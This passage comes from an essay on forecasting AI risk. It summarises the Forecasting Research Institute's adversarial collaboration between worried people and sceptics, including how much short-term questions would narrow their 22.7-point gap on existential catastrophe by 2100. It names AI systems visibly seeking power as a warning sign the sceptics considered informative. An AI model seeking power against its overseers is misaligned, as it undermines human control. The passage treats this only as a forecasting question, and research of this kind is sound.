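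Warning signs are more promising, provided both sides agree beforehand which ones matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find such signs with people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. The worried group's most informative questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. Progress in many AI capabilities, the subject of most AI contracts, hardly affected either group's view of the risk.

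Even good short-term questions would leave most of the disagreement about extinction unresolved. In the typical pairing of a worried person with a sceptic, their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 22.7 percentage points apart, and one of the best questions resolving by 2030 was expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points. Short-term questions about incidents and power-seeking can still show which population forecasts those things well, and they could reveal whether a crowd keeps predicting disasters that don't happen.
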